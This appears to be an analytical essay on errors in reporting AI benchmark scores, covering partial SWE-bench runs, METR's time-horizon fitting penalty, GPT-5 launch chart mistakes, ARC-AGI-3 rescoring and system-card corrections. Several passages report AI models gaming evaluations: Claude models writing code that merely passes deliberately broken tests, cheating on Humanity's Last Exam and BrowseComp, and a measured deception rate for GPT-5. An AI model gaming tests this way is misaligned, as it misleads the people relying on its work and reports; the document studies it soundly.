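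In September, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that the company had fixed its infrastructure and now used all 500 tasks. GPT-5 scored 72.8% in the new results, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*. That is within the range of 71.5% to 76.1%, but 1.7 points below Claude Opus 4.1's score. The August post still gives 74.9%, with its footnote.

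If GPT-5's results on the other 477 problems hadn't changed, it would have passed only about seven of the 23 omitted problems, or 29%. Those problems may be harder, but chance could also explain much of the drop. In addition, OpenAI had given GPT-5 an extra prompt in August telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly, and may not have used that prompt again.

The new denominator also changed the comparison between OpenAI's own models. GPT-5-Codex scored 74.5% on the 500 tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5 Codex designed for bug fixes and code generation*. That is slightly below GPT-5's August score but 1.7 points above GPT-5's score on the same tasks.

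The company Vals AI ran the 500 tasks independently and found GPT-5 3.8% ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, the previous best model in its tests. This is evidence that GPT-5 was strong, but OpenAI's 0.4-point lead was over a different model.

### Leads that survive the worst case

Scores on part of a test set can be enough to show which of two models would score higher on the full set. In August, OpenAI also reported 69.1% for its older o3 model on the same 477 problems, 5.8 points behind GPT-5. If two models are tested on the same subset and their scores differ by *d*, their difference on the full set is within (*N* − *n*)/*N* of *d·n*/*N*. For GPT-5 and o3, this gives 0.9 to 10.1 points, so GPT-5 would still score higher even if it failed all 23 omitted problems and o3 passed them all.

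Anthropic had also used a subset. In February 2025, its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* claimed the best result on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% on 489 of the 500 problems, according to Papernotes' notes on the model, *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*. Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race* says these were the problems compatible with Anthropic's infrastructure.

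The AI newsletter Towards AI reports the score as 62.3%. Counting the 11 omitted problems as failures lowers 63.7% to 62.3%, so the two figures probably describe the same results with different denominators. The model also scored 70.3% on the subset when a ranking step chose among several parallel attempts. On the full set, that score would be between 68.8% and 71.0%, depending on how many of the omitted problems the model solved.

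The omitted problems were much less likely to overturn Anthropic's claim than OpenAI's later one. o3-mini, one of the strongest OpenAI models then available, had scored 49.3%. If that score also comes from 477 problems, as in OpenAI's later tables, o3-mini could have reached at most 51.6% on the full set, still more than 10 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lowest possible score.

Anthropic had switched to the full 500 problems by the time of its Claude 4 models. OpenAI did the same in September 2025, five months before it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI still leaves out 16 problems in its evaluations.

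### Estimating the missing results

A developer can at least publish the lower end of the range. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, says GPT-4.1's score falls from 54.6% to 52.1% if the omitted problems count as failures. OpenAI's post about GPT-5 didn't include this calculation, although the possible drop was larger (3.4 points instead of 2.5) and the lead over a rival was small enough for the drop to matter.

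An outside analyst can often narrow the range by checking how other agents did on the omitted tasks. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, some of the 16 problems Epoch AI omits have tests that need network access, and others specify incompatible software versions. Omitting them could change a score by at most 3.2 points, for example if a model passed every other problem and failed all 16.

To estimate the likely effect of leaving out the 16 problems, Epoch AI looked at a public leaderboard that uses all 500. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% there, and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. Agents on the leaderboard had also solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so most of them are solvable. These results came from a different setup, but they make a 3-point error look unlikely.

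Anyone could try the same with the 23 problems OpenAI omitted, because both of its posts list them by name. Seven come from the plotting library matplotlib, so the omitted problems may differ in kind from the rest. Using results on those problems is therefore more useful than assuming they are average.

If the evaluator has run only a small part of the benchmark, the range of possible full-set scores is too wide to be useful. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four open-source maintainers to judge whether they would accept agents' code. They covered three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. A score of 60% on 95 issues would allow a full-set score anywhere from 11.4% to 92.4%.

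A random sample gives a much better estimate. Its standard error is:

√( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) )

A score of 60% on 95 tasks drawn at random from 500 has a standard error of about 4.5 points. METR's sample wasn't random, since it depended on which maintainers answered an unsolicited email. METR therefore checked it and found that agents' pass rates on these issues were representative of the whole benchmark. This is good evidence that the issues weren't unusually easy or hard for agents, but weaker evidence that the maintainers' verdicts were representative, because some projects may be stricter than others about code that passes the tests.

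### Partial runs of cyber tests

Cyber benchmarks are often small, so leaving out a few tasks can change the score a lot. The table compares the width of the range for several partial runs.

| Evaluation | Tasks run | Width of the range (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 489 of 500 | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI | 484 of 500 | 3.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI (until September 2025) | 477 of 500 | 4.6 |
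| Cybench, Anthropic | 35 of 40 | 12.5 |
| CVE-Bench, OpenAI | 34 of 40 | 15.0 |

Both developers blamed infrastructure for the missing cyber challenges. In Anthropic's tests on Cybench, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 89% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 96%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview passed 100%, according to the summary page *Cybench*. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on only 35 of the 40 challenges, so the model's score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 87.5% to 100%. *Section 3* describes the score as 100% "across all challenges", which a reader could easily take to mean all 40.

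Anthropic ran each challenge 30 times with most of these models and 10 times with Mythos Preview. These repeats make the score on the 35 challenges more precise but add no information about the other five. Those five could still matter, because scores on the 35 no longer distinguish the two strongest models. If both models would also pass the other five, the full benchmark is saturated.

A chart can also mix scores from the full test set with scores from a subset. On CyberGym, a benchmark about software vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on all 1,507 tasks, while the original CyberGym paper tested models on 300. Tech Jacks Solutions, which collected the scores, warns that showing them together overstates the gap between the models. The difference in tasks alone could widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether the 300 are harder or easier than the rest.

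### How the evaluator chose the subset

For any partial score, it matters whether the evaluator fixed the subset before the run. If the evaluator dropped only tasks that the model failed, the true score is the lower end of the range. OpenAI left out the same 23 problems for GPT-4.1 in April and for GPT-5 in August, so GPT-5's failures can't have influenced the choice.

It also matters whether the evaluator lists the omitted tasks, because readers can't look up other agents' results on those tasks from a count alone. OpenAI listed the tasks it omitted.

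Models in a comparison should be tested on the same tasks. GPT-5 was tested on the same tasks as o3 but not the same tasks as Claude Opus 4.1. When the tasks differ, the fairest fix is to rescore both models on the tasks they share. This requires per-task results, not just totals, and Anthropic could only add a note about OpenAI's smaller subset.

### Claude Opus 4.6 without METR's public tasks

A subset can meet all of these conditions and still give a very different result. METR keeps most of its task suite private, but the instructions and solutions for about 15% of the tasks are public. Models could have been trained on these, although each public listing includes a request that developers not do so. In March 2026, METR recalculated its time horizons using only the private tasks.

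Most models' 50% time horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, and some went up. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The range formula can't predict a change like this, because a time horizon isn't a share of tasks passed.

The public tasks included one of 66 very short tasks and 28 of 157 tasks from HCAST, METR's main collection. They also included all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of long machine-learning research problems. METR listed the public tasks that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, hadn't always solved.

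| Public task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: `which_does_worse` | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: `symbolic_regression` (level 2) | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: `nanogpt_chat_rl` | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: `rust_codecontests_inference` | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: `small_scaling_law` | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: `fix_embedding` | 50% | 100% |

METR concluded that the RE-Bench tasks caused almost all of the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the strongest model METR had measured at the time, so a few successes on long tasks could change its time horizon by hours.

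A jump like this could mean that the model had seen the solutions. When METR asked, Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. METR suspects instead that Claude Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation tasks like those in RE-Bench, since it also did particularly well on other tasks of this kind in Anthropic's tests.

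That explanation is plausible, although much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and a simple check could miss partial memorisation. METR considers a private-only horizon, which is 7 hours 11 minutes for this model, a reasonable alternative to its usual one. Leaving out the public tasks removes the risk of leaks, but it also removes all of RE-Bench, and with it a type of work at which this model is unusually good, so the two horizons measure different mixes of work. Testing the model on new private optimisation tasks of similar length would help show which of the two horizons is closer to its real ability.

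## Errors in the analysis after grading

After grading each run as a pass or a fail, evaluators still have to calculate the headline result. A simple benchmark score is the number of passes divided by the number of runs, but METR's time horizon comes from a fitted curve, and ARC Prize's score for ARC-AGI-3 depends on human baselines and weights. Mistakes in these calculations don't appear in the transcripts, so reading more of them won't reveal the error.

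### From passes to a time horizon

METR models an agent's chance of success at a task as:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* controls how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

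The fitted *h* and *β* are the values that make the observed results most likely. METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and each task's weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The 80% time horizon comes from the same two numbers:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

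For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and the slope *β* is about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. If *h* stayed at 12 hours, a slope of 0.5 would give 45 minutes and a slope of 0.7 would give 1 hour 40 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon.

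The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement. It can fall when a model gets better at the long tasks it usually fails, as METR (2026) explained in a January note on the measure's limitations. The extra successes flatten the curve, and the flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, even if the model's results on those tasks haven't changed.

### The penalty on the slope

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code didn't find the most likely *h* and *β*. It maximised this instead:

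*C* × (weighted log-likelihood) − *β*²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results, and *C* was set at 10. The second term is a penalty that grows with the slope. This technique, called regularisation, pulled every slope towards zero. At a slope of zero, a model would be as likely to finish a 20-hour task as a one-minute task. METR now says that pulling slopes towards zero is not well motivated, and calls the penalty a mistake.

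A flatter curve raises some horizons and lowers others. The penalty applies to *β* but not to *h*, so the fitted curve still predicts the right weighted total of successes, and flattening tilts it around the middle of the data.

Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so its curve tilts around a point where the model usually succeeds. A flatter curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the horizon. For a weak model, the curve tilts around a point where the model usually fails, so a flatter curve lowers the horizon. The table shows this for two invented models, assuming that each curve keeps the success rate in the first column.

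| Invented model | 50% horizon, slope 0.7 | 50% horizon, slope 0.6 | 80% horizon, slope 0.7 | 80% horizon, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: 75% success on 2-hour tasks | 9.6 hours | 12.5 hours | 80 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Weak: 25% success on 20-minute tasks | 4.2 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 34 seconds | 19 seconds |

The real error had the same pattern, raising the 50% horizons of strong models, lowering those of weak ones and generally lowering 80% horizons. When METR corrected it, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, but their 80% horizons changed more.

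METR fixed this by raising *C* from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. It left the penalty term in the code because that was simpler than removing it. It didn't need to rerun any models, since the passes and failures had all been scored correctly.

The penalty raised the horizons of recent models and lowered those of early ones, so it also made progress look faster. The effect on the trend was small, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling and the horizons in METR's January table span more than six doublings, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. The error matters more when estimating how capable a single recent model is.

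METR's confidence intervals couldn't have exposed the mistake, because METR calculates them by resampling families, tasks and attempts and repeating the fit with the same penalty each time. A better check is to choose *h* and *β* for an imaginary model, generate passes and failures from the formula, and see whether the code recovers the two numbers. Outsiders can also look for this kind of error because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data.

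### Why failures on easy tasks can raise a horizon

Even without the penalty, the curve is very sensitive to results on easy tasks. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to show a pass on every task under 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The new horizons imply a slope of more than 0.9, compared with about 0.6 before.

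The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so the fit heavily penalizes a failure on one of them. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. A flatter curve can avoid most of that penalty, but it also predicts higher success rates on the longest tasks.

An invented example shows the effect. It has only two task lengths, so a curve with two parameters can match both success rates exactly. The model makes 100 runs on 5-minute tasks and 100 on 4-hour tasks.

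| What happens | Passes on 5-minute tasks | Passes on 4-hour tasks | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machinery works | 99 | 60 | 1.08 | 5.8 hours | 97 minutes |
| Four spurious failures on short tasks | 95 | 60 | 0.66 | 7.4 hours | 54 minutes |
| Four spurious failures on long tasks | 99 | 56 | 1.12 | 5.0 hours | 87 minutes |

Four crashed containers can therefore raise the headline figure by more than a quarter or lower it by about 15%, depending on which tasks are affected. The increase is an exception, since spurious failures usually make a model look weaker. In METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, removing the seven faulty tasks raised the model's time horizon.

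The exception applies mainly to models near the limit of the suite. Of the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 had a substantially lower 50% horizon after the change to short tasks. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so few results constrain the far end of the curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, described even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

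Language models sometimes fail tasks they should find trivial, so not every failure on an easy task is spurious. Still, for a strong model, the failures on the shortest tasks are worth reading first, because there are few of them, they are quick to judge, and each can affect the horizon more than a failure on a long task. Repairing a broken 5-minute task may lower the 50% horizon, in which case the lower figure is the better estimate.

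A few results elsewhere in the range can also distort the fit. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from outside METR, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no successes on tasks of two to four hours, where METR had only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests. Those failures pulled the curve below the 95% confidence intervals for the model's results on tasks of 30 minutes to one hour and of one to two hours. Plotting the curve over the observed success rates, as the critique does, is a quick way to spot such a misfit.

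### Defensible alternatives to METR's curve

The penalty counts as a mistake under the test used earlier for other faults, because METR removed it once it understood the effect. METR still uses and defends the logistic curve. It said in January that a more flexible curve would be better, but that it wanted a method people could easily understand. It also had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters, and its analysis already requires about 300,000 fits. METR added the 80% horizon, which the simple curve distorts most, as an afterthought.

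In March, METR compared the effects of several other reasonable choices on recent models.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty (the mistake) | Up to 20% lower | Generally higher |
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower | Less affected |
| Allowing for noise in task lengths | About 30% lower, but possibly 0 to 60% | About 20% higher, but possibly 0 to 50% |

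One alternative multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has at least a 0.5% predicted chance of failure. Another replaces the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% more slowly. The simplest gives all models the same slope and estimates only *h* for each.

METR compared these curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results on the omitted family. The common slope gave the best predictions on both of METR's error measures. It lowers the estimated 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8. METR considers this choice of curve reasonable, and it changes the estimate more than the mistake did.

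The noise in task lengths creates a separate bias. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' task-length estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, which raises the horizons of models that solve those tasks. METR tried to measure this effect by adding more noise, recording how the horizon changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. This adjustment gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7 to 8 hours with four different curves. The method is speculative, and METR warns against reading too much into the results.

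Most of these alternatives lower the estimated time horizon. METR stresses that the results stay within its very wide confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two either way. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis, and leaving out the public tasks did cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. But because the plausible changes are mostly downward, the true value is probably in the lower part of the interval. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore probably too high, although it is correct under METR's stated method.

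Forecasting also requires choosing a model of how horizons grow over time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis of the January data, fitted four reasonable growth models. They fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but very different predictions for the future. Removing the penalty doesn't help in choosing among them.

### The charts at GPT-5's launch

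An error can also enter after the analysis, when someone draws the chart. In OpenAI's GPT-5 livestream on 7 August 2025, two charts had bars that didn't match their labels.

A chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 introduction compared scores on SWE-bench Verified. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%, and that the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. According to Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), 69.1% was the score of OpenAI's older o3 model, 30.8% was GPT-4o's, and 52.8% was GPT-5's without its reasoning mode.

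A viewer who looked only at the bars would have concluded that GPT-5 beat o3 even without reasoning, when it scored 16.3 points lower. The bars also exaggerated the 5.8-point lead that GPT-5 had with reasoning.

The other chart showed how often models behaved deceptively in coding tasks, and GPT-5's bar, labelled 50.0, was shorter than a bar labelled 47.4. The mistake was in GPT-5's label. OpenAI's revised chart gives the rate as 16.5%, which matches the height of the original bar, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. The wrong label made GPT-5 look about three times as deceptive as OpenAI had measured, so the two errors didn't both favour the company.

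OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same explanation on Reddit. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*, he said that one slide had accurate numbers but wrong bars, and that another had wrong numbers. OpenAI apologised and corrected the charts in its blog post. Kellogg had already noted a correction on the day of the launch. The drawing error did not affect the 74.9% score for GPT-5 in OpenAI's written announcement.

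Software that draws the bars directly from the results file prevents this kind of error. When a bar and its label disagree, neither is reliable until someone checks the underlying result. A reader who trusted the labels would have been right about the coding scores but wrong about the deception rate.

### New scoring rules for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize changed its formula for ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026, less than three weeks after the benchmark's launch. An agent's score on each level of a game depends on how many actions it needed compared with people:

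level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)²

At launch, the baseline was the number of actions the second-best human player used, and no level could score above 100%. Each game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1. The benchmark score is the average of all game scores.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes two problems that ARC Prize found with these rules. In at least one level, an early choice that a player had to make without enough information could rule out the shortest solution. The second-best player may have guessed right, and everyone else then lost points for bad luck. The second problem was that the cap prevented good levels from making up for a weak one, so a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%.

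ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the changes to 14 April. The baseline is now the median human player on each level, and a level can score up to 115%. When an even number of people completed a level, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players, so with four players the baseline is the third-place player.

Squaring makes the choice of baseline important. Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 10 actions, the median player took 20 and an agent took 40. Changing the baseline from the second-best player to the median raises the agent's score for that level from 6.25% to 25%, although its moves are the same.

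The higher cap can raise strong players' scores. In a hypothetical five-level game, an agent is far more efficient than people on the first four levels but needs 25% more actions than the baseline on the last. With the same baseline, it would score 88% for the game under the old cap and 98% under the new one.

The best frontier score at the benchmark's release rose from 0.37% to 0.50% after the revision, and the leading model changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 0.25% under the old rules. ARC Prize gives the overall effect as about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. The best frontier score rose by less than that, but the increase was about a third in relative terms, and someone comparing a March score with a May score could mistake it for progress. The launch post, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gave a different figure, 0.26%, which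 was GPT-5.4's score.

ARC Prize's revision fixed a flaw by removing the luck in the baseline, but it also changed the meaning of a perfect score. Because the baseline is now the median player instead of the second-best, a score of 100% requires roughly the efficiency of a typical player who finished the level, rather than that of an unusually good one.

In April the difference hardly mattered, because every frontier model scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra was completing levels in fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize, and it scored 99.9% with one of the two harnesses. The new rules never give a lower score than the old ones for the same moves, so Astra would have scored the same or lower under the March rules. ARC Prize could calculate that score from the saved action counts and the old baselines, without running the model again.

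## Correcting a published number and saying so

An evaluator that confirms a fault in a published score has to decide what to do with the number, and every option preserves some comparisons but invalidates others.

| Response | What it preserves | What it breaks | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the number in place, with a dated note | A single current figure | Copies of the old figure elsewhere, and any text that relied on it | METR's removal of the penalty on the slope |
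| Publish both figures | Comparison with scores that nobody has corrected | Agreement on which figure to quote | Claude Opus 4.5's 77.78% and 95.5% on CORE-Bench Hard |
| Rerun older models | Comparison among the models with new runs | Comparison with models that are no longer available | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Issue a new version of the test | The old scores, as results on the old version | Trends that cross the two versions | FrontierMath version 2 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
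| Withdraw the test | Readers' trust in future scores | The trend, which ends with the old scores uncorrected | OpenAI's retraction of its advice to use SWE-Bench Pro |
| Leave the number | Every existing comparison and citation | The accuracy of the score | HAL's TAU-bench rows, now marked as a lower bound |

The choice depends mainly on whether the saved runs are still usable. After a fault in the grader or the arithmetic, the evaluator can recompute every model's score from those runs, even for models that developers have since withdrawn. A fault in a task, container or cap requires new runs, which are possible only for models that are still available.

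Publishing both the original and corrected scores makes sense when the evaluator has corrected only one model's score, as on *CORE-Bench Hard*. Once every model has a corrected score, the original scores belong in a note.

Readers can tell from a new version number that something changed, but not how much. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends three-part numbers such as 1.0.0. The first part changes when the design of an evaluation changes significantly, the middle part for additions or adjustments, and the last for bug fixes. But a bug fix can move a score more than a redesign. Under this scheme, the repairs to CORE-Bench's grader would count as a bug fix, so a reader could easily assume that scores from before and after the repairs were comparable. The maintainer should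 therefore also say whether scores from the two versions can be compared.

### What became of the old figures

In January 2026, METR reported that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since the start of 2024, compared with 109 days on its old tasks. It gave a confidence interval for the trend since 2023 but not for the trend since 2024. METR published the 89-day figure before 3 March, when it fixed the penalty that had made progress look slightly faster.

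METR's tracker notes the correction in one line without giving the old values, and its text doesn't give a new doubling time. A rough calculation suggests the change would be small. Over 18 months, a doubling time of 89 days gives about 6.2 doublings. Subtracting a third of a doubling, the most the correction removed from recent horizons, raises the doubling time to about 94 days, or slightly more if the early horizons also rose. The 89-day figure is probably not far wrong, but anyone who quotes it should mention that it predates the correction.

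Old figures can also remain on a page that the evaluator keeps up to date. The tracker's main chart uses Time Horizon 1.1, but in August 2026 its FAQ still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, from the old suite. The January figure for the new suite was 3 hours 34 minutes. METR uses the old figure in an example about tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The new figure is outside that range, so METR would have to rework the example to update it.

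METR's January announcement also lists the old-suite horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as 173 minutes, although METR's November report gave 2 hours 42 minutes, or 162 minutes. The difference is tiny compared with the confidence interval, but METR doesn't explain it in the announcement, so readers can't tell whether it comes from a correction, new runs or a different version of the model.

The audits of the SWE-bench family led to even fewer changes in old scores. When OpenAI reported in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken, it quoted the benchmark's best scores without adjusting them and didn't restate any model's result. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 still gives 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 runs to 6 March, after OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified, but lists no change to a SWE-bench score.

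A dated note beside each of these old scores would have warned readers who find the launch post but not the audit, without changing the scores themselves. There is a reasonable argument for leaving them unchanged, because OpenAI had audited the problems that its own o3 model kept failing, and removing the faulty ones would have biased the results.

### Corrections in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic puts a dated change log at the front of several system cards. Two of these logs contain corrected evaluation results, those in the Opus 4.6 card and the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

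| Model and test | Old value | New value | Reason | Time after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, cheating on impossible tasks | 5% | 19% | An error that Anthropic doesn't describe | More than three months |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same test | 10% | 7% | Part of the same correction | More than three months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 70.7% | 70.6% | Not given | Less than 10 days |
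| Claude Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | Three more cases of cheating | About two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, BrowseComp with one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | Three more unintended solutions | About a month |
| Claude Opus 4.6, BrowseComp with several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | Eleven more unintended solutions | About a month |

The correction for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is the only large one. Anthropic gave the models coding tasks that it had secretly made impossible, for example by putting a bug in a test, to see whether they would report the problem or cheat by writing code that merely passed the test. The corrected figures are the cheating rates when the prompt told the models not to cheat. Anthropic published the right numbers on 5 August 2025 in its report on Claude Opus 4.1, but the original card kept the wrong ones until 2 September.

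The correction reversed the comparison between the two models. Anthropic first reported that, with the prompt, Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time and Sonnet 4 cheated 10% of the time. The corrected rates are 19% and 7%, so Sonnet 4 now appears to follow the instruction better. Anthropic changed the table but not its caption, which still describes Opus 4 as the best performer with this prompt and suggests that it may be easier to steer. The caption also says that the prompt reduced cheating by more than 9 times for Opus 4 and 4.5 times for Sonnet 4. Both models cheated 51% of the time without the prompt, so the corrected reductions are about 2.7 and 7.3 times.

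This caption contains only conclusions drawn from the old number, so searching the card for "5%" wouldn't have found it. Before publishing a correction, an evaluator should list every ratio, ranking, chart and claim that depends on the faulty number.

That list should include secondary measurements, such as the calibration errors that faulty questions inflated on Humanity's Last Exam. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports the same problem on TAU-bench, where almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures when evaluated on a verified subset of tasks. Correcting only the accuracy score would leave this error in place.

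BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. A better cheating detector flagged passes that the original detector had missed. For the single agent, Anthropic marked all three of these passes as wrong. For the group of agents, it instead blocked the leaked answers and reran the 11 affected problems, and eight of the new answers were correct.

Both scores fell by 0.24 points because each lost three passes. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the group's answers as wrong, the group's score would have fallen by about 0.9 points. The single agent might also have solved some of its three problems honestly, so its corrected score may be slightly too low. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent setup, so scores for the other setups still depend on the older detector.

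None of these corrections changed a safety classification. Anthropic gives each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determines the safeguards it needs. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at ASL-3, and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic had placed Opus 4 at ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons, and the cheating rate had little relevance to that decision. Because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds for the next level of autonomous research, Anthropic had relied largely on staff's impressions and a survey to rule out that level.

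Some corrections change the description of a test but not its score. Six days after releasing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one part of the model's *System Card* (2026). A score reached without a limit is weaker evidence of what the model can do with limited tokens, and another evaluator who applied the limit might have failed to reproduce it. In the card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) corrected the reasoning effort behind the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, from maximum to high. Anyone repeating the test from the original card would have used the wrong setting.

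Other edits have no effect on the results. The log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has only one entry, which fixes an author's name in a footnote. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' documents, counted 251 altered sentences in the Claude Sonnet 5 card on 14 July 2026. Many of the edits were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and ConductAtlas found no apparent change to the safety findings. If a log lists changed results separately, readers don't have to check hundreds of sentences to find one new number.

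These examples all come from Anthropic, so they don't show how often OpenAI or Google DeepMind correct their cards. After OpenAI repaired a faulty cyber scenario, it repeated GPT-5.2-Codex's doubtful pass on the faulty version in two later cards.

### Rerunning only some of the models

Change logs work well when an evaluator can correct a number from saved results, but when a correction requires new runs, some models usually keep their old scores. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It did not re-estimate the others because some were no longer publicly available, some (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

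Suppose model *A* has only an old score, *A*₁, and model *B* has only a new one, *B*₂. The difference between the published scores is:

*B*₂ − *A*₁ = (*B*₂ − *A*₂) + (*A*₂ − *A*₁)

Here *A*₂ is the score model *A* would have had on the revised test. The reader wants *B*₂ − *A*₂, the gap between the models on the same test, but the published difference also includes *A*₂ − *A*₁, the effect of the revision on model *A*. Measuring that effect requires running *A* again.

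METR's January estimates show how misleading a mixed comparison can be. Because these are time horizons, the table uses ratios instead of differences.

| Comparison | GPT-5 (minutes) | GPT-4, November 2023 version (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the old suite | 138 | 8.5 | 16 |
| Both on the new suite | 214 | 3.6 | 59 |
| Only GPT-5 on the new suite | 214 | 8.5 | 25 |

The last row is hypothetical because METR reran both models. If GPT-4 had already been unavailable, a reader would have seen a 25-fold improvement, which doesn't match the result on either suite.

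Comparing estimates from different suites can reverse a ranking. On the old suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138. METR's January announcement included a new estimate for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so someone who took the latest figure for each model would have put GPT-5 ahead by 214 minutes to 173. According to the tracker, METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max again on 3 February, presumably with an estimate from the new suite.

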